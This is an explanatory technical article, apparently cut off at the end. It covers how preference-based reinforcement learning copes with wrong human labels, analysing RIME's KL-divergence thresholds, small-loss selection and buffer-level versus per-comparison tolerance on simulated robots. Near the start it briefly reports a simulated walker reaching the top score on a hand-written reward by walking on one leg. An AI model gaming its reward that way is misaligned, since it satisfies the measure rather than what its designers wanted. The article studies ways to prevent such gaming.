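# Setting trust thresholds for noisy human feedback in preference-based reinforcement learning

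## How does an agent learn from human comparisons, and where do errors enter?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, mostly joint positions and speeds) and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps states to actions. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over time. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

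Writing the reward function is often the hard part of reinforcement learning. There is no neat formula for "walk naturally", and agents tend to find high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on a benchmark's hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they replaced that reward with 200 human judgements, the trained agent walked on both legs.

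In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from human comparisons of its behaviour. An annotator watches two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and says which is better. The two segments and the recorded answer, called the label, make up one comparison. A neural network called the reward model learns from many comparisons to predict a reward for each step, and the agent trains on those predictions. In the PEBBLE experiments with human annotators, each segment was a one-second clip, and no task took more than an hour of human time. However, those annotators were the researchers, who knew exactly what behaviour they wanted. Other people make more mistakes. The error rate, ε, is the share of labels that contradict the true reward.

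### From comparisons to a reward

Take two segments, A and B. Add up the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of each, and call the totals R_A and R_B. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the totals into a probability that A is the better one:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5. If R_A = 3 and R_B = 1, the gap is 2 and the model predicts a preference for A with probability 0.88.

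To train the model, write the label as a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the annotator chose A, (0, 1) for B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The cross-entropy loss is then

loss = − y(A) ln P(A ≻ B) − y(B) ln P(B ≻ A)

where y(A) and y(B) are the two entries of the label. In the example, a label for A costs −ln 0.88 = 0.13 and a label for B costs −ln 0.12 = 2.13. Training changes the network's weights to bring the average loss down. The force with which one comparison pushes on the gap between the totals equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. A label for A therefore pushes with 0.12, and a label for B with 0.88. If A really is better and the label for B is a slip, the slip pulls about seven times as hard as a correct label would. This gets worse as the model improves, because a more accurate model gives wrong labels lower probabilities.

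The same arithmetic yields a measure of how badly a label and a prediction disagree. The KL divergence between them is

KL = y(A) ln( y(A) / P(A ≻ B) ) + y(B) ln( y(B) / P(B ≻ A) )

For the label (1, 0), the second term vanishes and the first becomes ln(1 / P(A ≻ B)), which is −ln P(A ≻ B). So for any label with a clear winner, the KL divergence equals the loss, and both are minus the log of the probability the model assigned to that label. They are 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, 2.30 when it is 0.1, and 6.91 when it is 0.001. The two differ for ties, where an evenly split prediction has zero KL divergence but a loss of 0.69.

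*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels using two thresholds on this number. A label counts as trustworthy if the number is below the acceptance threshold, and the algorithm reverses the label if the number is above the flip threshold.

### The training loop

RIME modifies PEBBLE, and so do several of its rivals, so the PEBBLE loop is worth knowing in detail.

1. **Unsupervised pre-training.** A fresh policy moves at random, and no annotator can say which of two random twitches is the better walk. For roughly the first 10,000 steps the agent therefore earns a reward for novelty: the log of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state among those it has already visited. This gives it a varied stock of behaviour to show.
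2. **Querying.** At fixed intervals (every 20,000 steps on the walking task, or about 20 episodes) the program draws a large batch of segment pairs from the agent's past and sends some of them to the annotator. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Under ensemble disagreement, the program picks the pairs for which the three predicted probabilities vary most. PEBBLE's own default is to pick pairs with predictions close to even, but Cheng and colleagues use disagreement for every method they test.
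3. **Reward-model update.** The new comparisons join the old ones, and each of the three networks takes gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss.
4. **Recomputing rewards.** The program runs the updated model over every step that the agent has stored and overwrites the old reward.
5. **Policy update.** The agent goes back to acting, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, improves the policy. SAC trains a critic, or Q-function, to estimate the discounted reward that will follow a given action. It moves the estimate towards r + γV, where r is the step's reward and V is the critic's value for the next state. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates, with a bonus for staying random enough to explore. The r here is the reward model's prediction. The true reward never enters.

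Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget of labels runs out, after which the agent trains on with the last reward model.

Querying by disagreement sends the annotator the comparisons on which the three networks agree least, so the model's predictions are a poor check on the noisy labels that come back.

### How one wrong label spreads

The loop keeps two buffers. The preference buffer holds the labelled comparisons used to train the reward model. The replay buffer holds the agent's own steps (state, action, next state, predicted reward), which are used to train the critic and the policy. The preference buffer is much smaller. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), a run on the walking task lasts 500,000 steps and may use 500 labels, or one for every thousand steps.

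A wrong label enters the preference buffer and, at the next update, shifts the weights of all three networks in the wrong direction. The program then uses the distorted weights to recompute the reward of every step in the replay buffer, including steps no annotator saw. SAC samples its training batches at random from this buffer, so the critic starts learning from the distorted rewards at once.

Cheng and colleagues bound the damage. If the predicted reward is off by δ per step on average, the error in the critic's target for a fixed policy is at most

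δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

With the usual γ of 0.99, that is a hundred times δ in the worst case. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel along a trajectory, and an error that raises all rewards equally does not change which action looks best.

The recomputing step spreads the error from a wrong label, but without it, old steps would keep rewards from outdated models and the critic would have to fit a mixture of them. Lee and colleagues compared training with and without recomputing on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels and found that it improved learning substantially. Recomputing also spreads corrections, since a better reward model repairs every stored step in one pass. However, it doesn't repair the preference buffer, where the wrong label stays and affects every later update unless something removes or reverses it.

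Errors also affect which behaviour the annotator sees next, because the reward shapes the policy and the policy produces the segments for the next round. This change in behaviour is called distribution shift, and it happens even with perfect labels. Once a robot that used to fall over learns to stand and then to step, the reward model has to score movements unlike any in its earlier comparisons. This makes wrong labels harder to find, because a large mismatch between a label and the reward model's prediction can mean either a bad label or an unfamiliar segment. Most methods for cleaning noisy labels come from supervised learning and assume that all examples come from one fixed distribution. Cheng and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning breaks that assumption.

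### The test tasks

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated robots, where researchers can use a known true reward to generate labels, corrupt a known share of them and score the trained agent. The DeepMind Control Suite supplies the locomotion tasks Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, which use two-legged bodies that move in a plane, and Quadruped-walk, which uses a four-legged body. Agents are scored by episode return, the true reward they collect in one episode. Good agents on Walker score above 900.

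Meta-World provides robot-arm tasks, including Button Press, Sweep Into (push a ball into a hole) and Hammer. Starting positions vary randomly. Performance is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

Researchers usually use SAC trained on the true reward as the upper reference. Dividing a method's score by SAC's gives a normalised return, where 1 means that learning from comparisons lost no performance. The return can exceed 1, and Metcalf and colleagues report a few such values on Quadruped.

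### Simulated annotators and the cost of wrong labels

Real annotators are too slow for experiments that need hundreds of runs, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of simulated annotators, each of which departs from perfect judgement in one way.

| Annotator | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the segment with the higher total true reward |
| Skip | As Oracle, but gives no answer when both totals fall below a cut-off |
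| Equal | As Oracle, but answers "tie" when the totals differ by less than a cut-off |
| Myopic | Compares totals in which a step k steps before the end counts 0.9^k |
| Mistake | As Oracle, but reverses the answer with probability ε = 0.1 |

The cut-off for Skip and Equal is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a segment of the same length, so it rises as the agent improves. Myopic gives early steps very little weight. In a 50-step segment, the first step counts about 0.6% as much as the last. Another annotator, Stoc, samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true rewards, so it errs mostly when the two segments' totals are close. Mistake errs at random, regardless of what the segments contain. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies errors that do depend on the content.

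Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and an older algorithm against these annotators. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. On Quadruped, they even did better with Equal, which can declare a tie, and Skip, which can decline to answer, than with Oracle, which must always choose. Both often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, a common remedy that softens each label from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05), helped only slightly.

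Metcalf and colleagues later repeated the comparison and published figures for PEBBLE. These are normalised returns, averaged over the whole of training and over ten runs:

| Task | Labels | Oracle | Mistake (10% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

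In B-Pref, the effect of 10% wrong labels depends on the task. Performance drops sharply on Quadruped and Sweep Into but barely changes on Cheetah, and the drop on Walker is small compared with the spread between runs (a standard deviation of nearly 0.2). Later papers tend to cite B-Pref for the claim that this error rate can severely damage performance, which is fair for Quadruped and Sweep Into but not for the other two tasks.

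On Quadruped, at least, collecting more labels of the same quality does little to make up for labelling errors. With Oracle labels, going from 500 to 2,000 comparisons raises the normalised return from 0.56 to 0.94. With one label in ten wrong, the same increase raises it only from 0.48 to 0.55.

Higher error rates also reduce performance on the easier tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained PEBBLE on Button Press with 10,000 labels and measured success rates of 93% at ε = 0.1, 22% at 0.2 and 18% at 0.3. On Walker with 500 labels, the returns at the same three error rates were 749, 490 and 230.

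Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task, which is about four times the error rate of the Mistake annotator. This result comes from only five people and one task, and some of the contradictions may be reasonable disagreements with the experts about what a good backflip looks like.

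## How can a wrong label be recognised, and what is done with it?

A stored comparison doesn't show whether its label is right. A second annotator could check it, but that uses up another label. RIME therefore compares each label with the reward model's prediction and treats the labels that the model fits badly as suspect. This approach, called small-loss selection, comes from image classification. It can work even though the model learned from the same labels, because networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

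### Why correct labels have small losses early in training

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on real images and on noise. In one test they trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starts. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time, while the noise examples differed much less in difficulty. They conjecture that the easy examples follow simple patterns, which a network reliably learns within the first pass. They also found that networks trained on noise learned much more intricate boundaries between the classes.

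In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), a 34-layer network learned to classify small photographs, 40% of which had a randomly flipped label. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs, but later it memorised the wrong labels. A filter has to work in the early phase, when a wrong label still has a high loss because the network's prediction follows the pattern in the other labels.

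The same thing should happen with comparisons. Suppose that many of them pair an upright robot with a fallen one, and that 30% of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.3). While the model is undecided, every label pushes on it with equal force. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, which leaves a net push towards "upright is better" of 1 − 2ε, or 0.4 of the total. To fit a wrong label as well, the network has to learn something peculiar to those two segments, such as an unusual joint angle, and that takes longer. It eventually does so because the push from correct labels weakens as the model fits them, while the push from wrong labels grows.

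*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a two-layer network and artificial data, in which each example combines a signal that determines its true class with a patch of random noise. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every example to its true class, whatever the label. The loss is then at most ln 2 (about 0.69) for every correct label and at least ln 2 for every wrong one, so a cut-off at ln 2 separates the two. In the second stage, the network memorises some of the wrong labels by their noise patches. Its error rate on test data that reuse those patches is then at least half the lower of the two classes' label-flip rates.

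The proof assumes flip rates below one half, a fixed data distribution, and inputs with more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. With 500 labels, that would be over 250,000 numbers per example, far more than a short clip of a robot's joint readings contains. The theorem therefore makes the two stages plausible for reward models but doesn't establish them. Some direct evidence comes from language models, where *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models have trouble fitting noisy preferences, which cause sharp fluctuations in training.

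RIME's reward networks are large enough to memorise their labels. The connections between two of their 256-unit layers alone have 65,536 weights, while the main experiments on Walker use at most 1,000 labels. The ensemble may be little help in recognising wrong labels that its members have memorised. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that separately trained networks which had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training examples and differed substantially only on new inputs. If reward models behave in the same way, all three members of an ensemble would agree with a memorised wrong label.

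### The bound behind RIME's threshold

Small-loss selection needs a rule for which losses count as small. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes many methods that keep a set fraction of the labels, those with the lowest losses, but choosing the fraction well requires a guess at the error rate. Cheng and colleagues instead derive a cut-off from how well the model fits the correct labels.

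Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. Take a comparison in which A really is better.

1. The correct label would be A, so −ln P(A ≻ B) ≤ ρ, which means that P(A ≻ B) ≥ e^(−ρ).
2. The two probabilities sum to 1, so P(B ≻ A) ≤ 1 − e^(−ρ).
3. If the annotator mistakenly chose B, the KL divergence of that label is −ln P(B ≻ A), which is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)).

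The bound means that if the model fits all the correct answers well, it must fit the reversed answers badly. For small ρ, 1 − e^(−ρ) is close to ρ − ρ²/2, so the bound is approximately −ln ρ + ρ/2. The next term in the series is −ρ²/24, so this approximation is very good for small ρ and slightly too high.

| ρ | Lowest probability of a correct label | Lowest KL of a reversed label (exact) | −ln ρ + ρ/2 |
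|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.89 |

Correct labels have a KL divergence between 0 and ρ, and reversed ones start at −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). The two ranges are separate only if ρ < −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). This rearranges to e^(−ρ) > 1/2, or ρ < ln 2, the same number as in the result of Han and colleagues. Under this condition, the model gives every correct answer a probability above one half. The theorem thus guarantees separate ranges only if the model already ranks every pair correctly, and then one could find the wrong labels by looking for those that contradict its predictions.

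When ρ is above ln 2, a cut-off at the exact bound still rejects every reversed label if the assumption holds, but it also rejects correct ones. At ρ = 1, it accepts only labels with a probability above 0.63, although correct labels may have a probability as low as 0.37.

The assumption is also stronger than it looks. If a comparison has a wrong label, the preference buffer doesn't contain the correct one, so Step 1 applies the limit ρ to an answer that the network has never seen and may have been trained against. If the network has memorised the wrong label, the assumption fails for the comparison that matters. The theorem assumes that small-loss selection is valid and derives a number from that assumption, but it doesn't address the order of learning.

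Ties cause a separate problem. Even a perfectly predicted tie has a loss of ln 2, so if the data include a correctly labelled tie, ρ can't be below ln 2 and the guaranteed gap disappears. RIME's published algorithm avoids this by measuring ρ as a KL divergence, but the proof doesn't cover that measure. If two segments are equally good, the model predicts 0.5, and the annotator picks A, the label's KL divergence is only 0.69, however small ρ is.

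RIME uses the approximation as the base of its acceptance threshold, in the form −ln ρ + αρ, with α set to 0.5. It then adds a term for uncertainty, so that correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour are more likely to be accepted.

### Accept, discard or flip

RIME's two thresholds allow three outcomes for each label. It trains on accepted labels unchanged and on flipped labels with the preference reversed, and it discards labels that fall between the thresholds.

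On Walker, the acceptance threshold settled at 0.972, including the uncertainty term. The flip threshold is fixed at 3 ln 10, or 6.91. The KL divergence of a clear-cut label is minus the log of its predicted probability, so these thresholds correspond to probabilities of e^(−0.972) = 0.378 and e^(−6.91) = 0.001.

| Predicted probability of the label | KL divergence | Predicted total of the chosen segment | Outcome |
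|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.378 | Below 0.972 | Higher, or lower by less than 0.5 | Accept |
| 0.001 to 0.378 | 0.972 to 6.91 | Lower by 0.5 to 6.9 | Discard |
| Below 0.001 | Above 6.91 | Lower by more than 6.9 | Flip |

The method keeps a label with a predicted probability of 0.4, even though the model gives the opposite label a higher probability. It discards a label with a probability of 0.01 and reverses one with a probability of 0.0005.

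RIME discards or flips labels on the basis of modest differences in predicted reward. Its reward model predicts a reward between −1 and 1 for each step, and a segment has 50 steps. A deficit of 0.5 in the total is therefore only 0.01 per step, but it is enough to get a label discarded. A deficit of 0.14 per step, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.001, gets the label flipped.

It may seem odd to accept labels that the model considers more likely wrong than right. However, the annotator's answer is evidence too. Suppose that the model's probabilities are accurate, that it hasn't trained on the label in question, and that annotators err at random at rate ε. If the model gives the label a probability q, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the label is correct at

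q(1 − ε) / (q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε)

The probability that a label is correct exceeds one half whenever q is greater than ε. At an error rate of 0.3, a label with q = 0.378 is correct with probability 0.59, so accepting it is reasonable. At an error rate of 0.1, the break-even point falls to q = 0.1, and a threshold of 0.972, which corresponds to q = 0.378, would discard many labels that are probably right. On Button Press, RIME's threshold settled at 0.711, which corresponds to q = 0.49, so the filter accepted few labels to which the model gave a probability below one half.

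The same formula gives a label at the flip threshold a 0.2% chance of being correct when ε is 0.3. If the model's probabilities were reliable, the formula would justify flipping labels long before that point, but those probabilities are often unreliable. Wrongly flipping a label also does more harm than wrongly discarding one, which only wastes a query, because it adds an error to the training data that agrees with the model's existing mistake. This is a good reason to set the flip threshold much higher than the acceptance threshold.

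Flipping a label should have little effect at first, because the model already gives the reversed answer a probability above 0.999 by the time the label qualifies. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted reward difference therefore starts below 0.001. Nevertheless, Cheng and colleagues found that flipping improved scores in most of their tests, which they attribute partly to more confident predictions. A flipped label also resists later changes, because its gradient grows if other comparisons move the prediction back towards the annotator's original answer. Their training loss, as written, could strengthen this effect because it adds the average over accepted labels to the average over flipped labels. With 600 accepted and 20 flipped, each flipped label counts 30 times as much as an accepted one.

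RIME can reverse any of these decisions. It keeps the original labels in the preference buffer and applies the thresholds again at every query session, so a discarded label can return if the model changes.

*Preference VLM* (2025) uses RIME's bound and both thresholds but gets its labels from a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. It draws comparisons at random from the middle band and, instead of discarding them, sends them to human annotators as far as the budget allows. Human effort therefore goes to pairs for which neither the vision-language model nor the reward model gives a reliable answer.

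### Where ρ comes from

The theorem requires the largest loss among correct labels, but which labels are correct is unknown. After each update, RIME instead sets ρ to the largest KL divergence among the labels it has just accepted or flipped. The filter's output thus determines how strict the filter will be next time, and there is no independent test of the assumption.

ρ can therefore be too low. Suppose the losses of correct labels run up to 1.5, but the filter has kept only those below 0.5. RIME then uses ρ = 0.5, which gives a base threshold of 0.94. With the true value of 1.5, the exact bound would be 0.25. RIME accepts every label with a KL divergence between 0.25 and 0.94 without the guarantee that the theorem was meant to give.

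Memorisation makes this worse. If the network fits all its accepted labels closely, including some wrong ones, ρ might fall to 0.05. The base threshold then rises to 3.02, and RIME accepts labels to which the model gives a probability as low as 5%. A good fit loosens the filter whether the model has learned the task or memorised errors. An accepted wrong label that the network can't fit helps, because it raises ρ and tightens the filter. At ρ = 0.9 the base threshold is 0.56, so a label needs a probability above 0.57. But a correct label that is hard to fit also raises ρ, and because ρ is a maximum, one such label is enough to tighten the filter.

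A small set of expert-checked comparisons, kept out of training, would give an independent estimate of ρ. It would have to include the kinds of behaviour the agent currently produces, so someone would need to update it as the policy changes.

The practical formula can depart far from the theorem, as it does at the starting value. RIME begins with ρ = ∞, meaning that nothing is known about how well the model fits correct labels. The exact bound is then zero, and a filter based on it would accept no labels, so training could never begin. The approximation −ln ρ + ρ/2 instead falls to a minimum of 0.31 at ρ = 2 and then rises without limit, so at ρ = ∞ the filter accepts every label.

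Accepting everything is a sensible way to start, but it results from using a small-ρ approximation where it doesn't apply. Standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates −ln ∞ + ∞/2 as "not a number", and any comparison with that value is false, so a literal implementation would accept nothing in the first round. The published pseudocode has no special rule for this case. It also doesn't prevent a label above the flip threshold from entering the first training set twice, once as given and once reversed.

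On Walker at an error rate of 0.3, the first session yields 100 comparisons, about 30 of them wrong. If RIME accepts them all, the first measured ρ is the largest loss among the 100 labels. If ρ is 2, the base threshold for the next session is 0.31, and a label needs a probability above 0.74 to be accepted. If ρ is 5, the threshold is 0.89, and a probability above 0.41 is enough. Above ρ = 2, a larger loss makes the filter more lenient, which is the opposite of what the theorem implies.

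### Correct labels that look wrong

Even with a good estimate of ρ, a large mismatch can have more than one cause. The simplest is a near-tie. *TREND* (2025) points out that the label is often not meaningful when two behaviours are qualitatively similar. For such a pair, a small error in the reward model can determine whether the label is rejected, since a predicted deficit of 0.01 per step is enough.

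Losing one such label does little harm because the segments are about equally good, but selectively discarding many can reinforce the model's errors. Suppose annotators split evenly over many similar near-ties, and the model slightly overrates one side. The filter keeps the labels that agree with the model and discards those that disagree. The remaining labels then seem to support a difference that doesn't exist, and the next update makes the model more confident of it.

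Rare behaviour also causes false alarms. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes how networks learn easy examples first and leave some correctly labelled ones with large losses, particularly if the data are imbalanced. A robot's first successful steps are rare, so a correct label on them can look like an error. These false alarms are harmful because correct labels that contradict the model's predictions are the ones that would improve it most. RIME even reverses such labels if the model is confidently wrong.

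Such mistakes lead to further mistakes, and *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* identifies this as a weakness of sample selection generally. To limit the problem, before any labels arrive, Cheng and colleagues train the reward model to predict the novelty reward used in unsupervised pre-training, so that the first filtering decisions don't come from random weights. How much this helps the filter presumably depends on how often the more novel of two segments is also the better one.

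Wrong labels can also go undetected. According to the survey, small-loss selection fails when the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap heavily, as they do when errors follow a pattern. Li and colleagues placed errors where the KL divergence would be small to get them past RIME's test, though this didn't hurt performance on every task.

All of this assumes that most labels are correct. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% and 55% of human labels contradicted the true reward in two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. At an error rate of 60%, the net push of 1 − 2ε is −0.2. If the errors were random, a network would first learn the reverse of the true reward, and a filter would discard the correct labels as outliers.

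Human errors are probably not that random. An error rate above 50% suggests that the annotators shared a standard that the reward function doesn't capture, since carelessness alone would produce a rate of at most 50%. Small-loss selection would then favour labels that fit the annotators' standard. This is a failure only if the reward function better describes what the robot should do, and a loss threshold can't determine whether it does.

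## Should tolerance be set for each comparison or for the whole buffer?

The base threshold, −ln ρ + αρ, depends only on how well the reward model fits the labels that the filter has let through, so it doesn't account for behaviour those labels don't cover. RIME therefore adds the same amount of tolerance for every stored comparison. Cheng and colleagues also tried setting the tolerance separately for each comparison, according to how uncertain the model was about it. This did worse, although it sounds like the better design because only some labels concern unfamiliar behaviour.

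### Why correct labels need some slack

Suppose a walking robot has so far only stood still or fallen over, and leaning forward has usually ended in a fall. The reward model will then give leaning a low reward, even though the robot has to lean to take its first step. If an annotator correctly prefers the step to standing still, the model might give that label a probability of 0.3, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.20. At ρ = 0.8 the base threshold is 0.62, so the filter discards the label. The model keeps rewarding the robot for standing still, and the filter discards the next correct label about stepping too.

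*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes such errors to the limited coverage of the preference buffer. Reward models are reliable on behaviour that resembles their training comparisons but less reliable on other behaviour. Distribution shift therefore causes these errors to recur at every stage of learning.

A higher cut-off keeps these labels but also lets in wrong ones. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on photographs with human labels, about 40% of them wrong. Over the first 30 passes through the data, some correctly labelled photographs had average losses above 1.2, as high as those of mislabelled ones, so a cut-off on the loss couldn't separate the two.

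For hard photographs of dogs, the predicted probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, while for cats mislabelled as dogs, "cat" rose slightly faster than "dog". The method keeps a label if its lead over every other class tends to grow. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the equivalent test would be whether the label's predicted probability rises. However, the test requires many measurements of each label, and a reward model's training data change at every query session.

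### One allowance for the whole buffer

RIME's full acceptance threshold is

τ_lower = −ln ρ + αρ + β_t·s_KL

where s_KL is the standard deviation of the KL divergence over the stored comparisons and β_t is a weight that falls from 3 to 1 during training. The idea is that unfamiliar data make the training loss fluctuate, so a wide spread of mismatches suggests that the agent's behaviour has changed. At each query session the program applies one value of τ_lower to all the labels it has, old and new.

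This makes it a threshold for the whole preference buffer. The replay buffer supplies the segments for new comparisons, but its steps have no labels and aren't used to calculate s_KL.

s_KL responds less to new behaviour as the preference buffer fills. Suppose the old labels have a mean KL divergence of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.45, and 100 new labels on unfamiliar behaviour have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Adding the new labels raises s_KL from 0.45 to 0.61 if the buffer held 100 old labels, but only to 0.50 if it held 900, as it does before the last session on Walker. The extra tolerance also applies to every label, including wrong ones from the first session about behaviour for which the model now predicts preferences well.

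Wrong labels widen the spread of KL divergences even when the behaviour stays the same. If the model gives every correct answer a probability of 0.8, correct labels have a KL divergence of 0.22 and wrong ones 1.61. This makes s_KL 0.42 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.64 if 30% are, so more noise makes the filter more lenient. Under Bayes' rule, the filter should become stricter, because the break-even KL divergence falls from 2.30 at ε = 0.1 to 1.20 at ε = 0.3. s_KL is therefore a rather crude signal of distribution shift.

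RIME's final thresholds put an upper bound on s_KL. Late in training, β_t is 1 and the base threshold is at least 0.31, so Walker's final threshold of 0.972 means s_KL was at most 0.67. On Button Press, the final threshold of 0.711 means it was at most 0.40. With a spread this small, few labels can be extreme mismatches. If s_KL covers every stored label, at most about 1% of Walker's labels can have been above the flip threshold of 6.91 by then.

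### A separate allowance for each comparison

In the sample-level version, γ_t·s_P replaces β_t·s_KL. Here s_P measures the ensemble's disagreement on one comparison as the standard deviation of the three networks' predicted probabilities, and γ_t is another weight. Cheng and colleagues expected the predictions to vary most on unfamiliar data, so this term would add the most tolerance there, where it is needed. They also tried adding both terms to the base.

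Here is an example in which the versions treat the same labels differently. Take ρ = 1, which gives a base threshold of 0.5, and let s_KL = 0.45, β_t = 1 and γ_t = 3 (a value chosen for illustration). Two new labels arrive:

- **Step label.** The annotator prefers the robot's first step to standing still. The three networks give this answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.65. The mean is 0.35, so the KL divergence is 1.05, and s_P is 0.245.
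- **Standing label.** The annotator chooses between two clips of the robot standing, which the model knows well. The networks give the chosen answer probabilities of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42. The KL divergence is 0.92, and s_P is only 0.016.

| Added term | Cut-off for step label | Outcome | Cut-off for standing label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Discard | 0.50 | Discard |
| β_t·s_KL | 0.95 | Discard | 0.95 | Accept |
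| γ_t·s_P | 1.23 | Accept | 0.55 | Discard |
| Both | 1.68 | Accept | 1.00 | Accept |

At an error rate of 0.3, Bayes' rule gives the step label a 56% chance of being correct and the standing label 61%, so the buffer-level and sample-level versions each discard one label that is probably right. The sample-level version makes the better choice on this example because the step label it keeps could teach the model that walking is better than standing, while the standing label could teach it very little. With the same weights, adding the two terms always gives a higher cut-off than using either alone, so it also lets in more wrong labels.

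The result for the step label depends on the program averaging the three networks' probabilities before it computes the KL divergence. If it averaged their KL divergences instead, the mismatch would be 1.49, and the sample-level version would discard the label. When the networks disagree on the answer, averaging their probabilities pulls the prediction towards 0.5, which provides some tolerance before any s_P term is added. RIME's published equations contain a single prediction and don't specify which quantity to average.

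Image classification has other ways of giving individual examples more leeway. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* ranks examples by their average past loss minus a bonus for those the filter has rarely selected. In one version, the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of selections, so an example selected once gets four times the bonus of one selected 16 times. The bonus gives neglected examples a trial in training, which shows whether their loss falls. It starts small because neglected correct labels are hard to distinguish from wrong ones, and training on wrong labels does harm. Pan and colleagues describe DIST, which bases each example's threshold on the network's highest past confidence on that example.

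### The test on Walker

Cheng and colleagues tested the table's four versions on Walker-walk with 1,000 labels, an error rate of 0.3 and ten runs. The version with s_KL did best. They suggest that disagreement jumps at every query session and often makes the filter accept new data too readily, which keeps the threshold from settling.

This explanation fits RIME's query selection, which picks queries on which the networks disagree, so new labels start with a high s_P. The filter is therefore most lenient towards the whole new batch, and on Walker about 30 of the 100 labels in a batch are wrong. Once the networks have trained on the accepted labels, their predictions should move closer together and s_P should fall, until the next session adds another batch with high disagreement.

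Newer methods also use ensemble uncertainty to choose queries. *UBP2* (2026) ranks candidate pairs by the mean plus the standard deviation of the predicted probability across the ensemble. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the variance of the predicted probability across ten networks. Either method would probably have the same problem if it also based its tolerance on the quantity it uses to choose queries.

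New labels can also change the base threshold, because ρ is the largest KL divergence among the labels that RIME has accepted or flipped. In the example, the version with both terms would accept a label with the same disagreement as the step label and a KL divergence of 1.6. If training didn't reduce that divergence, ρ would rise to 1.6 and the base threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, so accepting one doubtful label would make the filter stricter for all the others.

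Still, one task is thin evidence for buffer-level thresholds in general, for several reasons:

- Cheng and colleagues explored values for β_t on this same task, with the same number of labels and the same error rate, and found RIME sensitive to the weight of the uncertainty term. They don't report a value for γ_t or any attempt to tune it.
- RIME's returns in this setting have a standard deviation of 139 between runs. If the other versions vary as much, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 62, so a gap of less than about 120 could easily be chance. The paper shows the four versions only as learning curves.
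- Three networks give a poor estimate of disagreement. A standard deviation calculated from three values is typically off by about half its size, compared with a quarter for ten values.
- All the errors in the test are random. If annotators made more mistakes on unfamiliar behaviour, extra tolerance there would do more harm.

The test also doesn't show whether this explanation is correct. Choosing queries at random would help check it, because new labels would no longer have unusually high disagreement. If the sample-level version then performed as well as the buffer-level version, the problem would be using disagreement both to choose queries and to set tolerance. For now, the result is a good reason to avoid that combination, but we can't conclude much from it about per-comparison thresholds that use a steadier measure of uncertainty.

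### Trusting only confident predictions

Other methods do the opposite and give labels more weight when the model is confident. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020), a person watches a simulated robot arm reach for a target, and a classifier infers from the person's brain signals, recorded by EEG, whether they noticed a mistake. Each label therefore rates one action as good or bad and is not a comparison. The classifier was right between 55% and 73% of the time, depending on the person.

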